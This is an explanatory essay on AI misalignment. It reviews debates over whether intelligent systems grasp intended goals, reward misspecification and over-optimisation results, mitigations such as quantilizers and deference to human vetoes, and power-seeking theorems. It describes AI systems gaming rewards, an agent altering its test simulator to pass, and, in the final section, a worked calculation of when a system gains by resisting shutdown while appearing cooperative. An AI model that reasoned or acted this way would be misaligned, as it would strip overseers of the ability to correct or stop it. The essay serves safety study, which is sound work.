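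They are describing different machines. One tries to raise the programmers' approval, and it could do that by rewiring the programmers. The other needs their approval before it carries out any plan, including a plan to rewire them, which they would reject. The second machine is clearly safer, but somebody still has to define what counts as a plan and make sure that the programmers see an honest and complete description of it. The council would reject a plan to kill all residents, but it might approve the same plan if it were described only as road closures.

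The 2014 paper predicts that a machine with this flaw would notice the contradiction and modify itself to become safe. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later version, Loosemore says only that it would become "(probably) safer". If there is no contradiction, the machine has no reason to make this change.

### Pinker's version

Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, considers a machine that has the goal of maintaining the water level behind a dam and floods a town to do it. He calls such scenarios self-refuting. They assume an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet so "imbecilic" that it causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. (They also assume that people would give it control without testing it.)

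Earlier in the same essay, however, he comes close to the orthogonality thesis himself when he says that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He is arguing against the fear that clever machines will want to dominate people, but the point also applies to the dam. A brilliant machine could understand perfectly that the town will flood and still have no goal that the flood would hinder.

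Pinker adds that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so engineers couldn't forget to install it. But a machine can weigh only the goals it has. If the dam controller's only goal is the water level, it has no conflict to resolve.

### Bensinger's reply

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped found, had argued directly against premise 3 in 2013. The slogan for his argument is "the genie knows but doesn't care". He imagined a genie clever enough to grant any wish. It would understand the wish, perhaps better than the person making it, but would still act on its own values, because understanding a wish does not create a motive to grant it.

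Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, points out that the slogan is easy to misread as describing a disobedient genie. Bensinger's genie pursues the objective in its code exactly, but doesn't care what the programmer meant by it.

Bensinger also explained why programmers can't leave the problem for the finished machine to solve. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he considers an instruction to drop the original values and become friendly once the machine is intelligent enough to understand friendliness. Programmers have to code that instruction too, before they fully understand human values themselves. If they get it slightly wrong, the error keeps shaping the machine's behavior long after the machine understands friendliness better than they did.

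MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett also quotes, compares this with evolution. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure to serve reproduction don't give up contraceptives. They understand the process that made them but feel no duty to it, and their reasoning doesn't collapse under the contradiction, although Loosemore's argument suggests it would. The comparison is limited because natural selection has no intentions and could not train anybody to respect them, whereas developers can try to train a machine to respect theirs. But it still shows that premise 3 is not true of intelligent beings in general.

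### Where an intention can get lost

An intention may have to survive three conversions before a trained system acts on it, and it can get lost in each.

*From wish to instruction.* The council wishes for residents to travel and arrive alive. What it says is "end road deaths".

Engineers can't let a program practise on a real city, so they train it in a traffic simulator and reward it for a low death count. If the simulator has no ambulances, ambulances don't affect the reward.

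Training strengthens whatever earned the reward, and several goals may fit what was rewarded. If simulated deaths always fell when traffic thinned out, the system may learn to pursue empty roads, and keep pursuing them in a real city where emptying another road saves nobody.

If an AI is trying to do what the speaker wants, greater understanding lets it make up for gaps in the instruction. It can infer what the council left out and ask about anything it can't work out.

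A model's understanding of what people want can also fix the training signal, but only if designers use it for that, for example by having a capable model judge the simulated cities instead of relying on a count alone. The trained system's own understanding doesn't help, because its reward is the same whether or not it can see what is wrong with that reward.

The last loss is the hardest to repair, because understanding more doesn't by itself change what a system has learned to pursue. It may even hide the problem. A system that pursued empty roads but understood the council would know which answers the council hoped to hear, so it could give the same answers in a test as a system that shared the council's aim.

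### Barnett's challenge

This debate was about hypothetical machines until recently, when language models began to take instructions in ordinary words and usually interpret them as the speaker intended. Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that year, was evidence against some of MIRI's earlier warnings.

Barnett disputes the claim that it would be hard to specify a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person can, a task MIRI called the value identification problem. He does not accuse MIRI of predicting that AI would fail to understand people. He collects passages in which MIRI researchers treated value identification as difficult. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk he retold the story of the sorcerer's apprentice and called it a pretty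 realistic depiction of AI.

Barnett thought GPT-4 was already on the way to being such a function. It usually gave a reasonable answer when asked whether an outcome was good. It also did so openly, whereas a machine that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. Developers could therefore ask a later model to judge outcomes and use its judgements as another machine's goal. Barnett didn't expect AI systems in the near future to fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron.

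MIRI's side replies that the warnings were always about motives. By Barnett's summary, which he admits is a rough caricature, MIRI's researchers think about 99% of the problem is getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal, and 1% is choosing the right goal. A system can describe good outcomes accurately without caring whether they happen, and Barnett agrees that GPT-4's answers don't show that it cares.

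The evidence from GPT-4 shows that a machine can fill in what the council left unsaid, and that engineers could use its judgements to build a better reward than a death count, but it doesn't show what a system trained on that reward would learn to pursue.

MIRI's researchers misjudged the order of events, though. In 2010 Yudkowsky endorsed the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. If that were so, a machine that understood the council would almost be able to overrule it, leaving people little time to use its understanding. Barnett quotes Bensinger later acknowledging that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early.

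A year after publishing the essay, Barnett restated his main point, now stressing that language models don't just understand instructions but carry them out as the user intended. This is evidence for premise 3, because it concerns what the systems do. It is less clear how much it proves, because for most everyday requests, doing what the user meant is also the best way to win the user's approval. For these requests, a system that pursued approval would behave the same way as one that pursued the user's aims.

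### Herd's middle position

*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (Herd, 2023) takes its title from Mitchell's opening statement in a public debate. She said that the example of the climate machine that eliminates humanity rests on the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence", a term Herd traces to Loosemore. He agrees with MIRI's main point that understanding what people mean doesn't make a machine want to do it. But he thinks writers on AI safety then wrongly concluded that a machine's knowledge doesn't help in giving it the right goal.

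The lesson made sense when those writers expected machines to improve suddenly and unpredictably. A machine might become uncontrollable before anyone could intervene, so its designers would have to set its goals before it had learned anything about people. The large neural networks behind current AI have learned at a fairly predictable pace. Herd proposes that developers stop the training partway, when a system knows a good deal about human values but isn't yet dangerous, and define its goal by pointing to something it has already learned. Developers can't ask a finished superintelligence how to build its predecessor, but they can use a half-trained system, which largely answers Bensinger's worry about timing.

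Reinforcement learning from human feedback is already a common way to steer a model towards what people want. People judge the model's responses, and training shifts it towards the kind they prefer. A limited number of judgements affects its behaviour in many situations, because the model already has well-formed concepts that the judgements can pick out. Developers can also build an agent around a language model and state its main goals in words, which the agent follows in their ordinary sense.

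Herd describes a more direct method, proposed by Steve Byrnes, for systems that learn by reward and contain a "critic", a part that determines what the system values. Developers would get the system to represent a concept such as human flourishing, identify which of its units became active, and set the critic to assign a high value to that pattern.

With this approach, the council could replace a program that minimises a count with an agent that aims to make the roads safer in ways residents would welcome. That aim includes many things nobody has to write down, such as keeping the ambulances.

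Herd calls these plans sketches. He doesn't think human feedback is promising by itself, and he says that wording a goal wisely is still a real problem. Even if the plans worked, the system would match human values only loosely, in situations like those it met in training. He leaves open whether the match would last as the system learned more, modified itself or faced new circumstances. Human judgements might also point the system to "what residents would say they welcome" instead of "what residents would welcome", because the two are very close.

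### Which premises survive

If engineers write the goal as a formula, a capable machine could satisfy premises 1 and 2 and still act on the formula. Premise 3 is then false, unless the designers build in something like Loosemore's check and give it priority. The argument from absurdity fails for this kind of machine, which is the one in the classic thought experiments but doesn't resemble today's language models.

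If a system learns its goal from rewards, whether premise 3 is true depends largely on whether training included cases where the intended action differed from the easiest way to score well, and rewarded the intended action. The system's intelligence doesn't settle the question. In the simulator without ambulances, a system that removes every vehicle gets full marks. It could later read about ambulances, understand that the council wants them, and remove them anyway.

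In ordinary use, premise 3 is usually true of systems trained to follow people's intentions. If asked to end road deaths, such a system would be far more likely to recommend lower speed limits than mass killing. This is because its developers trained it to act on what people mean, and intelligence alone would not have been enough. Even in a very intelligent system, that training could fail in circumstances it never covered.

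In the car example, premise 2 is the weak point for these systems. If the councillors haven't decided how much mobility to give up, a system that tries to follow their intention has to ask them or guess. If it has the authority to close roads, a wrong guess could affect the whole city even though the system was trying to do what they meant.

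## Why optimising an incomplete goal leads to extremes

The overreach argument predicts that leaving just one thing out of a goal can have extreme consequences. If the council forgot to mention mobility, for example, residents could lose far more than a few convenient roads. An objective that contains only safety gives mobility no value, so a strong optimiser will sacrifice any amount of it for the slightest gain in safety and stop only when none is left.

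### Two goods and one budget

A city has 10 units to divide between safety and mobility. What the residents get from the division is

value = ln(safety) + ln(mobility)

where ln is the natural logarithm, which climbs steeply at first and then flattens. People with hardly any mobility would gain a lot from a little more, while people with plenty would barely notice. The city starts with 2 units of safety and 8 of mobility, then hands the budget to a machine whose objective is safety alone.

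| Safety | Mobility | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first the machine does what the council hoped, and value rises to its maximum of 3.22 at an even split. The machine's score keeps improving as it adds more safety, but value starts to fall. By 8 units of safety the residents have lost everything they gained, at 9 they are worse off than when they started, and as safety approaches 10 the value falls without limit.

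Near any given split, extra safety is worth 1/safety per unit, and the mobility given up for it is worth 1/mobility per unit. At the start, the gain is 1/2 and the loss is 1/8. At an even split both are 1/5, and a machine whose goal included both would stop there. At 9.9 units of safety, the machine is giving up mobility worth 10 per unit for safety worth 0.1. A weaker machine that couldn't raise safety above 5 would have stopped at the best split, but the council might well have replaced it with a more capable one.

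### When the loss has no limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. A person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. The person's utility, U, is continuous and increases with every attribute. The robot can't raise every attribute indefinitely, because a constraint function, C, also increases continuously with each one and must stay at or below zero. Each attribute has a minimum value, and the robot keeps optimising until its objective is as high as possible.

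If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out ends at its minimum, though that minimum might be tolerable. For example, if the objective counts safety but not mobility, the robot could turn some of any mobility left into safety and score higher, so a state with mobility left wouldn't be final.

Their main theorem shows when a robot will eventually push utility down to any given level or below, however low that level is and whichever attributes the objective mentions, provided that an unmentioned attribute has a low enough minimum. This happens if and only if, for every utility level u, the possible states worth at least u form a compact set. A compact set is closed and bounded, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u.

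Diminishing returns are nearly enough to meet this condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂s) ÷ (∂C/∂s), which is the utility that a little more of it would add, divided by the resources it would use up. The set is compact if three things are true:

- Each sensitivity never rises as its attribute grows, and eventually falls towards zero.
- Utility and resource use are both sums, with a separate term for each attribute.
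- An extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources.

In one illustration, the designer of a content recommendation service cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. If the objective includes only two of these, the designer's utility ends up lower than at the start, no matter which two are chosen.

The guarantee holds only if the conditions are met. Suppose a contract with a tram company ensures that mobility in the two-goods city never falls below 4. The machine then has to stop at 6 units of safety, where the value is 3.18 and the residents are better off than before. With a floor of 2, they would end up exactly as well off as they began. If value were safety plus mobility, every division between the two would be worth 10 and the machine could do no harm. The theorem also describes where a fixed objective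 eventually leads, not how quickly, so if someone switches the machine off at 5 units of safety, it will only have made the residents better off.

In the traffic example, the harm depends on how far the things left out of the objective can fall. If mobility is left out, removing all the cars doesn't reduce it to zero, because people can still walk, and whether life is tolerable at that level depends on the city. If the residents' lives are left out, the number of residents can fall to zero.

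### Counts that should reach zero

A further weakness of safety goals is that they usually count something bad, such as accidents, so a machine can get a perfect score by doing nothing. A self-driving car could avoid hitting anyone by never leaving its garage, for example, whereas a machine that has to make paperclips must at least do something.

Road deaths are the product of two numbers:

deaths = kilometres travelled × deaths per kilometre

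Suppose a council asks a machine to minimise road deaths, which equal kilometres driven multiplied by deaths per kilometre. The council wants the machine to lower deaths per kilometre, but reducing driving is often easier, and with no driving there would be no road deaths, however dangerous the cars are. If the council measured deaths per kilometre instead, parking every car would no longer help. But the machine could then send empty cars round an empty ring road all night, which would improve the rate without saving anybody.

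If the target is zero deaths, the machine also has to keep going until it reaches zero, and preventing the last few deaths usually requires the largest sacrifices. In the toy city, redesigning the streets prevents seven deaths for each point of mobility lost, while then destroying the cars prevents less than half a death for each further point lost.

Some of the events an AI is told to reduce may even prevent worse ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The agent is rewarded for keeping outages low and for passing periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are deliberate shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Outages fall, but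 the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

### The cars that never merged

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) produced a small version of this in simulated traffic in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They studied four settings: traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood glucose control for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They chose a true reward for each setting and wrote nine faulty proxies in all. They then used reinforcement learning to train agents with neural networks of different sizes on the proxies, and scored them on the true rewards.

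Some of the proxies gave the right things the wrong weights, some replaced the intended measure with one that only sounds similar, and one covered only part of the road.

| Setting | Fault in the proxy | Did larger networks do worse on the true reward? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
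| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In the third case, cars join a highway from a ramp. The agent controls some of the cars, and the rest follow a standard model of human driving. The true aim is a short average commute, but the agent is rewarded for a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp. Cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to brake for them, so the average speed rose. The average commute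 got longer, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

This is a milder form of destroying the cars, since the agent improved the figures by preventing some people from travelling. It could not do anything more drastic because it controlled only the acceleration of its own cars.

The change came suddenly as the networks grew, a kind of jump that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Anyone who extrapolated from the smaller networks would have expected the cars to go on merging. Checking whether the proxy tracked the true reward might have given a warning in this case, because the two were negatively correlated. But this was the only such case they found, and in most of the others the correlation was strong and positive, yet agents sometimes still exploited the proxy.

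Other forms of ability besides size also mattered. In traffic, agents that could adjust their speed more finely earned about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward. Giving the COVID agent better information, through more testing for infections, slightly lowered its true reward. In Riverraid, longer training raised both rewards at first, then lowered the true one.

Two of the five failures are debatable, though. In the COVID setting, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, which counts as a failure only because early restrictions might be unpopular. In the glucose setting, larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, their treatment cost more overall, but many patients would prefer it.

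Riverraid also produced something like the car that never leaves its garage. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally flew better and earned more of the true reward too, but some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level. The clock kept running, so the plane built up survival time without shooting or going anywhere.

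### Over-optimisation since 2022

With language models, the true reward is what people want from an answer, which is expensive to measure. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict people's judgements, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Over-optimisation begins when the scores keep rising but the answers get worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this cheaply by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training proxies to imitate it. They tracked how far optimising against a proxy moved the language model from its starting point using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities to every answer. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off and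 fell.

Their results differ from those of Pan and colleagues in one respect, because greater ability did not make the models worse. Larger language models gave better answers overall and gained less from the optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller ones.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much optimisation a given amount of human judgement can support. In their model, the improvement over the starting point is at most

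σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in the quality of possible answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in which a judge picked the better of two answers, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise this limit and may do harm.

In their experiments, proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters learned from up to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best achievable gold score grew with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This relationship explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, but growth with log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the fact that growth was slow. Under the √(log M) form, and ignoring constants, doubling the improvement would require raising the number of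 comparisons to its fourth power, so a team with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

This result is milder than the theorem about missing attributes. The proxies in these experiments contained too little information about the gold model's preferences, but their designers hadn't left out any particular attribute.

Over-optimisation can still be severe. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on four. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The decline started early: on a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model had moved from its starting point, was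 still below 0.01 at that stage, so a limit on it would have had to be extremely tight to prevent the decline.

A single measure of success can also hide damage. In the robot experiments in *CriticHack* (2026), task success rose during training while one kind of failure became more common. Similarly, a traffic system could improve the city's overall figures while cutting off one district. Developers can collect new human judgements and retrain the reward model, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this only slows over-optimisation, and each further round helps less.

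### How much a safe goal has to contain

Marklund and colleagues try to calculate how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make its objective safe. They first compare two machines built without any information about what people want. One is a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent, understands its surroundings perfectly and pursues a random goal, so it might rearrange the world beyond recognition. The incompetent robot is much safer. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value is below a threshold set between the values the two machines would achieve.

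Under their assumptions, an agent that fully optimises its objective can stay above the threshold only if the objective contains at least this much information about what people want:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V, ε)

V is the safety threshold, and ε is roughly the value that a random goal would produce. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε. p is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome if it tries.

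With invented figures of V = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective must contain 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if p or ε is extremely small, and Marklund and colleagues think both are. They estimate that fully specifying one future for a coding agent might take terabytes. The agent might be unable to reach that future, so the designer would also have to specify perhaps millions or billions of alternatives.

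The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. But someone who knows that it is wrong to kill the residents of one district doesn't need separate instructions for the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that this kind of generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem. Their extension still treats the groups as unrelated to one another, whereas people's values are connected.

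They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even an objective with very little information in it can leave people better off than without the AI, as long as the optimisation is weak enough.

### Ceilings and penalties

One way to weaken the optimisation is to give the machine a target it can reach. A satisficer takes the first plan x it finds with a score U(x) of at least some threshold t. But extreme plans pass the threshold too. If the toy city's target is 30 road deaths or fewer, all four options qualify, including killing everyone, and the choice depends on the order in which the machine considers them. A machine designed to be as certain as possible of meeting the target would again choose a city with no people in it.

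Designers could also subtract a penalty for side effects:

score = safety − λ × (mobility lost)²

In the two-goods city, a λ of 1/6 makes the machine stop at 5 units of safety, the ideal point. With λ at 1/12, it goes on to 8 units, and the residents gain nothing. With λ at 1/16 or less, it uses up all the mobility. To choose the right λ, the council would have to know how much mobility is worth, and if it knew that, it could have put mobility in the objective.

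Penalising change in general would not require a list of everything people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe one proposal that penalises an AI for large differences between the probable states of the world and what they would have been if the AI had never existed. They also prove that if a robot keeps every unmentioned attribute exactly constant, any gain in its score is a real gain. But they consider it hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. Holding all those things constant may also leave the robot little it can do. In the two-goods city, where the whole budget is already in use, a machine that had to keep mobility at 8 could not improve safety.

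### Choosing at random from the good plans

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a different compromise, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with a machine that has the task of making money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a collection of ordinary plans, such as those that human traders or city engineers might propose. It ranks them by its objective, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of these at random. Leaving aside ties at the cut-off, the formula in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives the probability of choosing a plan x as

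Q(x) = P(x)/q if x is in the best fraction q, and 0 otherwise

where P(x) is the plan's probability among ordinary plans. No plan can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If an ordinary planner would choose some harmful action with a probability of 10⁻⁹, and q is 10⁻³, the quantilizer will choose it with a probability of at most 10⁻⁶. The designer doesn't need to know in advance what the harmful action is.

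*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains a rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, while someone who optimised as hard as possible might end up choosing only among bad apples. But *Embedded Agency* also raises the problem of where a trustworthy heap would come from. If ordinary plans are harmful more than a fraction q of the time, the bound is useless.

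Quantilizers therefore protect much better against killing people than against destroying cars. City engineers almost never propose killing residents, but perhaps one in a thousand of their plans would ban nearly all cars. If those plans have the fewest predicted deaths, a quantilizer with q = 10⁻³ could choose one every time.

Small risks also add up. A machine that makes a million independent decisions, each with a 10⁻⁶ chance of disaster, has about a 63% chance of causing at least one. A larger q lowers the risk but brings the machine closer to ordinary performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says satisficers and quantilizers are unlikely to be worthwhile, because they restrict the machine's planning everywhere, including where strong optimisation would be harmless. It describes training that ignores long-term consequences as more promising, citing 2025 work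 by Farquhar and colleagues in which short-sighted optimisation combined with human approval avoided reward hacking that takes several steps.

### Leaving the goal open

All these remedies leave the objective fixed and limit what the machine does with it. Russell and Hadfield-Menell have instead proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat human reactions as evidence. Suppose a plan is worth u to people, the machine doesn't know u, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine decides alone, the expected value is the larger of E[u] and 0, where E is the average under the machine's beliefs. If a well-informed person can veto the plan if u is negative, the expected value is E[max(u, 0)], which is never less.

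For example, a machine may estimate a 60% chance that closing a road would benefit the residents by 10 units and a 40% chance that it would harm them by 12. The average benefit is 1.2, so the machine would close the road if it acted alone. If it asks first, the residents will stop it when the closure would harm them, and the average rises to 6. The machine therefore has a reason to ask and to leave its off switch alone, without a separate rule for either.

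A machine that is sure the plan is good no longer has this reason to ask, because it expects to gain nothing by asking. If every goal it considers possible leaves out mobility, it may be quite sure that closing roads is good. The calculation also assumes that the person understands the plan and judges it correctly.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove something similar for a council that keeps revising the objective. At each step, the council should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those people care about most at that moment. In the two-goods city, it should name safety until the split is even, then stop the robot. The guarantee requires that the robot wastes nothing, lets people change its objective, and doesn't alter the world faster than they can respond. If the robot can waste resources freely, the only plan with a guaranteed result is to switch it off immediately.

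### How closely trained systems resemble the ideal

These theorems assume an optimiser that correctly predicts the outcome of every plan, searches every possible state of the world and never stops. No trained system meets these conditions. Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective that comes out of current AI development, but this claim does not cover the systems trained on those objectives. They point out that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the system's parameters, so the system is not explicitly optimising such an objective when people use it. Some researchers worry that it might still behave as if it were, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when a frozen system is safe.

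The merging cars show that a system can behave in extreme ways without optimising anything itself. The network turned positions and speeds into an acceleration and needed no plan to raise the average speed, because the training process did the optimising. That process could reinforce only behaviour that the agent had tried in the simulator, which limits the kinds of extreme that training can produce. For example, a traffic simulator would probably let an agent close roads but not kill everyone.

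A system can also become a stronger optimiser after training if someone builds a search around it. Aouad and colleagues built a simple version by sampling up to 8,192 answers to a question and keeping the one that the proxy scored highest. A city could ask a well-behaved language model for thousands of traffic plans and automatically adopt the one with the fewest predicted deaths. Selecting plans this way would favour extreme ones even if the model itself never did.

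*Embedded Agency* gives a reason not to be reassured by mild failures. It distinguishes four ways in which a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target, and suggests that they tend to appear in order as optimisation gets stronger. In the traffic case they might look like this:

- *Regressional:* the machine copies the junctions with the best safety records, some of which were only lucky.
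- *Causal:* it notices that streets with speed cameras have more deaths and removes the cameras, although the city had put them on the most dangerous streets.
- *Extremal:* it keeps thinning out traffic, which used to save lives, until ambulances can't get through.
- *Adversarial:* something with its own aims, possibly part of the machine itself, manipulates the count.

The legal model and the merging cars involved fairly weak optimisation of proxies that were easy to exploit. A stronger system might avoid their mistakes but still fail in one of the later ways, which nobody would have been able to observe in weaker systems.

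## Harm as a means to another goal

In the toy city, the machine kills the residents because their deaths achieve its target. A capable machine could also harm people whose deaths would not themselves achieve its target, because they could stop it or have resources it could use. For example, the engineers who run a road-safety system can switch it off, and the city's hospital has money that could pay for safer junctions. Both would be true however the council worded its instruction.

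The argument from absurdity doesn't cover this kind of harm, because the system hasn't misread its goal. It could take "end road deaths" exactly as the council meant it, with residents alive and able to travel, and still prevent more deaths if it locked the engineers out of the control room. If the objective is also too narrow, taking resources can kill people. Suppose that moving $10 million from the hospital to the roads would prevent five road deaths a year and cause thirty deaths on the wards. A system that counts only road deaths would move the money, even though the patients' deaths wouldn't improve its score.

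### What almost every goal requires

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless it was designed very carefully. Even if nobody programmed it to, the robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes his description of such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

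Bostrom generalized the idea in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. He argued that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in operation, keeping the final goal unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. For example, a road-safety system couldn't save lives if it were switched off, and it would stop trying to if someone changed its goal to keeping traffic fast.

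There are exceptions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) points out that an agent might change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because other agents would then be more willing to deal with it.

An agent can also have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but all would give way if anyone asked for something else. Each of them could get any pizza, so each has complete power over the order. People become obstacles only when they want something different and won't give way, so an engineer who is happy for the system to keep running is not an obstacle.

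### The theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues formalized part of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) and published the finished theorems in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. It picks an action in each state, and chance can also affect which state comes next. An optimal policy is a rule for picking actions that earns as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

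They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions and excluding the reward for its current state. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently switched off stays in one state, so it gets a single random number, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets the higher of two random numbers, which is 2/3 on average. With nine states, the average is 9/10. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve many different goals, and it doesn't have to involve controlling anyone.

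Turner and colleagues show which actions tend to be optimal by shuffling rewards among the possible outcomes. Suppose a traffic system can end up in one of three states: off, running the traffic lights, or running the buses. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Being off gets the highest reward in two of them, and a working state gets it in the other four. They prove more generally that, whichever rewards one starts with, at least as many shuffles make it optimal to avoid shutdown as to accept it, provided the agent can stay in some other state. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghosts, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

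The same reasoning can favour harmless behaviour. An optimal robot crossing a room tends not to smash a vase straight away, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options.

The shutdown result depends on these assumptions:

- The agent always knows which state it is in and acts perfectly for its reward.
- It cares only about its average reward over an endless future, so nothing that happens on the way matters.
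- Shutdown is permanent, but it can carry a high reward like any other state.
- "Most" reward functions means most shuffles, with every shuffle counting equally.

Real systems don't meet these conditions, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal, but they still expect their main conclusions to carry over. They also conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They haven't proved this, and they say that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking takes power away from others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extended the analysis to agents that learn a goal in training, and argued that such agents are likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. Clark notes that this work is also analysis rather than an experiment.

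### What shutdown costs a road-safety system

The theorem covers goals in general. With a known goal, it is possible to calculate directly what avoiding shutdown is worth.

Suppose a system expects to save 50 lives a year for 20 years, or 1,000 in all. At the end of each year there is a 10% chance that the engineers will switch it off for good, and nothing replaces it. The chance that it is still running falls by a tenth each year, so if it cooperates, the number of lives it can expect to save is

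50 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁹) = 50 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 439

Preventing shutdown is therefore worth about 561 lives to the system, which is more than it expects to save by cooperating.

But if the engineers catch the system trying to disable its off switch on the first day, they will end the project at once and the system will save nobody. If resistance has a chance p of succeeding, it saves 1,000 × p lives on average, which is more than cooperation saves only if p is above about 44%.

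| Yearly chance of shutdown | Lives saved by cooperating | Value of preventing shutdown, in lives | Chance of success needed to make resistance worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 910 | 90 | 91% |
| 10% | 439 | 561 | 44% |
| 50% | 100 | 900 | 10% |

A system that faces a 50% yearly chance of shutdown has very little to lose by resisting, far less than one that will probably keep running.

With a 10% yearly risk of shutdown and a 30% chance of resisting successfully, this system would cooperate, because 300 is less than 439. If its chance of success rose to 60%, it would resist. Its goal and its attitude to the engineers are the same in both cases. Someone who saw only the cooperation could easily conclude that the system respected the engineers' authority.

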